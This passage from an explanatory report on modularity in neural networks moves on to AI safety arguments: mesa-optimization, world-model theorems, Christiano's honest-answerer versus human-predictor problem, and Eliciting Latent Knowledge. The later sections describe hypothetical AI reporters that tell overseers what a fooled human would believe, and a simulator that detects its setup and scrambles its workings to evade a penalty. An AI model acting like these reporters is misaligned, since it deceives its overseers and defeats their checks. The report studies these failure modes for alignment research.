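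Boopathy and colleagues cite similar failures in 2022 experiments by Mittal and others, in which networks often failed to make the best use of the modules they had been given. They also cite studies of *routing* networks, which learn to choose a part for each input. Training these networks can be unstable, and the choices can collapse onto a few parts. The collapse can reinforce itself, because a part that starts out slightly better is chosen more often, so it gets more training and improves further while the others stay idle. A design with separate parts makes modules possible, but as in the experiment with sloping lines, the network may still need intermediate labels or some other help to use them.

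A narrow enough connection can make an intermediate computation necessary. If the part of the equality network that receives a and b passes on only one bit, and the network is right on all 256 inputs, that bit must encode whether a = b. Matching and non-matching pairs require opposite answers for any given c and d, so they can't share a bit value. If the connection could carry 16 values instead of two, this part could pass on a and b themselves and leave the comparison for later.

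An experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that the guarantee fails when the training data are incomplete. They trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function that depends only on x₁² + x₂², using only examples in which x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. One design processed each input separately, passed each result through a narrow connection as a single number, and then combined the two numbers. It usually worked just as well on inputs with opposite signs. A fully connected network did not, and neither did a network with the same narrow connection whose first layer could mix the inputs. The researchers built these modules in by hand, so the result doesn't show that their noise-based penalty would help a network handle new combinations.

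In two or three of 20 runs, the network with separate parts found a different solution. Each part essentially squared its input but kept the original sign, and the later layers ignored the sign of the total. This gives the right answer when the inputs have the same sign, but when the signs differ, the squares partly cancel and the answer is wrong. These networks had modules where the designers intended, but the modules computed the wrong quantity.

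## What does this imply about whether an AI system contains a planner or an honest answerer?

The modules so far have been small, such as a test of whether a = b or a lookup of a singer's name. Two arguments in AI safety apply the same comparison to much larger parts of a system. One concerns whether training will produce a system that searches through possible plans or one that responds directly to each situation. The other concerns whether a system trained to answer questions will report the information it has or predict what a person would say.

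### Searching for plans or responding directly

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a trained network might become an optimizer whose objective differs from the one its developers trained it on.

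The score of each plan is an intermediate computation, and a network that goes straight from situation to action is a direct solution. The search need not be a module, though. Hubinger and colleagues mean that the network as a whole carries out a search, not that it contains a separate planning agent. An engineer could replace the objective only if the network kept it in a separable part.

They argue that varied tasks favour search, and they support this with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. The environment contains N situations, each needing a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to give the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, and training spreads the remaining bits evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

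(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. The table takes P = 10,000 and f(x) = x² as an illustration.

| Situations | Best x | Bits per situation from training | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search has the advantage here because every situation uses it, while a direct response helps in only one. Extra output heads favoured a shared code for the same reason. But this result depends on the model's assumption that direct responses never overlap. If one rule of thumb works in hundreds of situations, training can reuse that too, and the advantage of search shrinks.

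Compression can favour search even without varied training data. In one example, a network is trained only to output a path through a single long maze. If the path has 1,000 turnings with two options each, listing them takes up to 1,000 bits. A general maze-solving program might take 500, so a strong preference for short descriptions would select the program. For a maze with 300 turnings, the list would be shorter.

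Limits on computation time, by contrast, favour direct responses over planning. A planner that compares every sequence of ten two-way choices has to evaluate 1,024 plans each time it acts, whereas a direct response relies on work already done during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit for a problem can be an optimizer. Whether a system contains a planner therefore depends on which kind of simplicity training favours. The time limit is looser for a network that can store intermediate results and return to them, such as a language model that writes out its reasoning.

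Gradient descent also has to reach the search algorithm. As with parity, much of the algorithm may need to be in place before any of it improves the answers. A network that has to predict people might learn part of the algorithm in order to model their planning, and could then reuse that part for its own search. But we can't count on such reuse, because some networks learned two separate adders rather than reusing one.

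These considerations were theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues chose not to offer a trained network as an example, partly because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer to test for.

### A world model that need not be a module

To plan, a system must be able to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must encode such predictions, however it was designed or trained. Their term *world model* means an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

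The theorem applies to environments that have finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other, and that the agent can observe fully. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A researcher can then work out each P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

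For P = ½ and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent, and still at most 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

The proof resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's actions show which it is pursuing. When r is 60, "more than 60" is the better bet. A perfect agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70, so the researcher can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

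Agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind can make choices that give no information about the environment's transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that goals combining just two subgoals are enough.

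The theorem doesn't show that capable agents must contain a world-model module. An agent could store its choice for each of the 100 bets, from r = 0 to r = 99, in a table. The first 70 entries would be "more than r" and the other 30 "at most r". The researcher can recover 0.7 by finding where the entries change, but no entry contains that number and the agent never computes it. As with an overly flexible probe, the extraction procedure does some of the computing itself. If the door became stiffer and opened only 30% of the time, an engineer would have to rewrite 40 entries, whereas in a modular agent changing one number would be enough.

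A complete table soon becomes impractical. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action, so there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten combinations. There are only 2,000 one-step probabilities. An agent of limited size that handles most of those sequences probably stores something closer to the 2,000 probabilities. That conclusion comes from the compression argument, and the theorem adds only that the agent must contain the information in some form.

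Even a compact world model could be mixed up with everything else the agent does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points to the brain, where the parts that make predictions are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process the senses. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, but they cite evidence from other researchers that planning can emerge in agents not designed to plan.

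### Reporting what it knows or predicting what people say

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a problem that arises even if a system has a separate world model. Suppose developers train a system to watch video of recent events and answer questions about what will happen next. The training answers come from people who watched what followed. Christiano compared two systems that this training might produce, both of which work out what will happen. The *intended model* then translates the result into words, while the *instrumental model* predicts what the people who supplied the training answers would say.

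The intended model and the instrumental model give the same answers when those people are right, but different answers when they are mistaken or deceived. If someone secretly blackmails Alice, the intended model reports the blackmail, while the instrumental model answers as a person who never noticed it would.

Christiano feared that the instrumental model would be simpler than the intended one. A good world model already includes people and how they talk, so the instrumental model can reuse this knowledge to predict their answers with little extra machinery. The intended model needs its own rules for putting facts into words. Reuse therefore favours the unwanted model here, whereas it favoured helpful modules in the earlier examples.

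Christiano supposed that the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion, honest translation takes 10,000 and predicting human answers takes 1,000. The honest model then takes N + 10,000 bits, and the instrumental model, which predicts human answers, takes N + 1,000. If each extra bit halves a solution's starting probability, or *prior*, the instrumental model starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the honest one.

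### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed changing the training procedure so that honest answering recovers its own cost. The network would have two output heads, one for the honest answer and one for the predicted human answer. In the idealised version, a random process fills in the weights in two stages:

1. It draws both heads and part of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
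2. It draws the rest of the world model, including those facts, and keeps redrawing this part until the two heads agree on the training questions.

An example, original to this report, shows how the redrawing saves bits. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely models of a human, and only one uses words correctly. Specifying that one normally takes 10 bits. If the first stage has already used 10 bits to specify what the words mean, the agreement requirement rules out the other 1,023 models. Specifying the human model then takes no additional bits, so the total is 10 bits either way.

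In general, if a fraction q of the possible second stages meets the requirement, the redrawing multiplies the probability of each of those stages by 1/q, which saves log₂(1/q) bits. In Christiano's illustration, a fraction 2^(−10,000) of the possible human models uses language correctly. The two heads take 11,000 bits to specify and the constraint saves 10,000, so the total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model.

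Christiano expected a tie at best, because the network could always make the heads agree by copying one into the other. The constraint should therefore never save more bits than honest answering requires. To break the tie, he suggested adding questions that ordinary human labellers get wrong but a more careful process gets right. A model that predicts ordinary labellers would fail on those questions, and one that predicts the careful process might take more bits to specify.

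### Hubinger's accounting

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, worked through the proposal with Christiano by looking for unintended models that would take fewer bits to specify. The model most damaging to the original version relies on the first stage being able to impose any condition on the second. Instead of requiring the heads to agree, the first stage could require the world model to predict one part of each training video from the rest. That condition alone might determine most of the world model, including how people use language. Adding honest answering would then save almost no additional bits.

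Hubinger fixed this by applying the condition to every possible input, so that it no longer contains information about the training data. But people would answer wrongly on many of those inputs, and there an honest head should disagree with the predicted human answer. The repaired version therefore also has to check whether a person could understand the question, and it requires agreement only if they could.

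The table shows the resulting complexities in bits, using Christiano's figures for the two heads. H is the complexity of the human model, c is the complexity of the check, and S is the number of bits the constraint saves.

| Part | Instrumental model | Intended model |
|---|---|---|
| The world apart from people | Same | Same |
| Predicting human answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest answering | 0 | 10,000 |
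| Check for human understanding | 0 | c |
| Human model | H | H − S |

The intended model wins only if S is greater than 10,000 + c. If Christiano is right that S can't exceed the 10,000 needed for honest answering, the intended model never wins, and it ties only if the check adds nothing (c = 0). The extra questions would have to make up the difference.

Hubinger also found a reason to expect S to be tiny, and called it the "rocks for brains" problem. The condition holds if the heads agree or if the person can't understand the question. The simplest human model that meets it therefore describes a person who understands nothing. If that description takes 100 bits, at least one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible human models meets the condition, and S is at most 100. Hubinger judged this "basically fatal" to the repaired version. A possible way out is to define, without referring to the human model,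 a set of basic questions that people reliably get right, provided the definition is short.

### Does the scheme only strengthen the old preference?

A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. If both heads must always give the same output, the procedure amounts to drawing the same function twice. A function with probability p would then have probability p², which only strengthens the network's existing bias. On Christiano's figures, the 9,000-bit advantage of predicting human answers would double to 18,000 bits.

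Hubinger replied that this would be true if the first stage fixed the shared world model and the second stage filled in the heads. In the intended arrangement, the first stage fixes two different heads and leaves a gap in the shared world model where the human model belongs. The heads process the same facts differently, so they agree only if the second stage fills the gap with a model of a person who uses language correctly. Requiring them to agree therefore narrows down the human model.

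The reader also asked why the network wouldn't replace the condition with one that is always true. Hubinger answered that it could, but it would then have to specify the human model in full, which makes it the instrumental model in the first column. The reader accepted the logic but saw no reason to expect the savings to be large enough. Hubinger's reply answers the claim that the scheme can't change the prior. Whether the scheme changes the prior enough depends on S, and "rocks for brains" suggests that it doesn't.

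### What became of the proposal

The idea reappeared in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and has a predictor for what a camera will show. A second component, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, an honest reporter says the diamond is gone, while one that simulates a human viewer says it is safe.

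The report considers several penalties that might favour the honest reporter. Penalising long descriptions works only up to a point, because translating the predictor's state may get more complicated as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a person stays the same. Penalising computation is more promising, because the honest reporter can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video. But if those inferences are easy enough, the simulator could still need less computation.

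The successor to the two-headed scheme penalises reporters that work with many predictors. An honest reporter depends on how one predictor stores its facts, so most changes to that predictor would turn the reporter's answers into gibberish. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it would work with any predictor that supplies one. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, so it plays the same role as the bits saved in the earlier scheme.

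This strategy has a counterexample too. A simulator could first test whether it is attached to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it isn't. It would then work with few predictors and avoid most of the penalty. Two proposals submitted for the Alignment Research Center's 2022 ELK prize would also have penalised any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The organisers replied in *ELK prize results* that a simulator with deliberately scrambled workings would be hard to convert and could still be simpler than an honest reporter.

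*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the center's competition, described the problem as unsolved "in the worst case" because the center could describe a failure for every strategy it had considered. The post added that these failures might or might not occur in practice. Such a counterexample shows that a strategy can't guarantee an honest answerer, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator instead.
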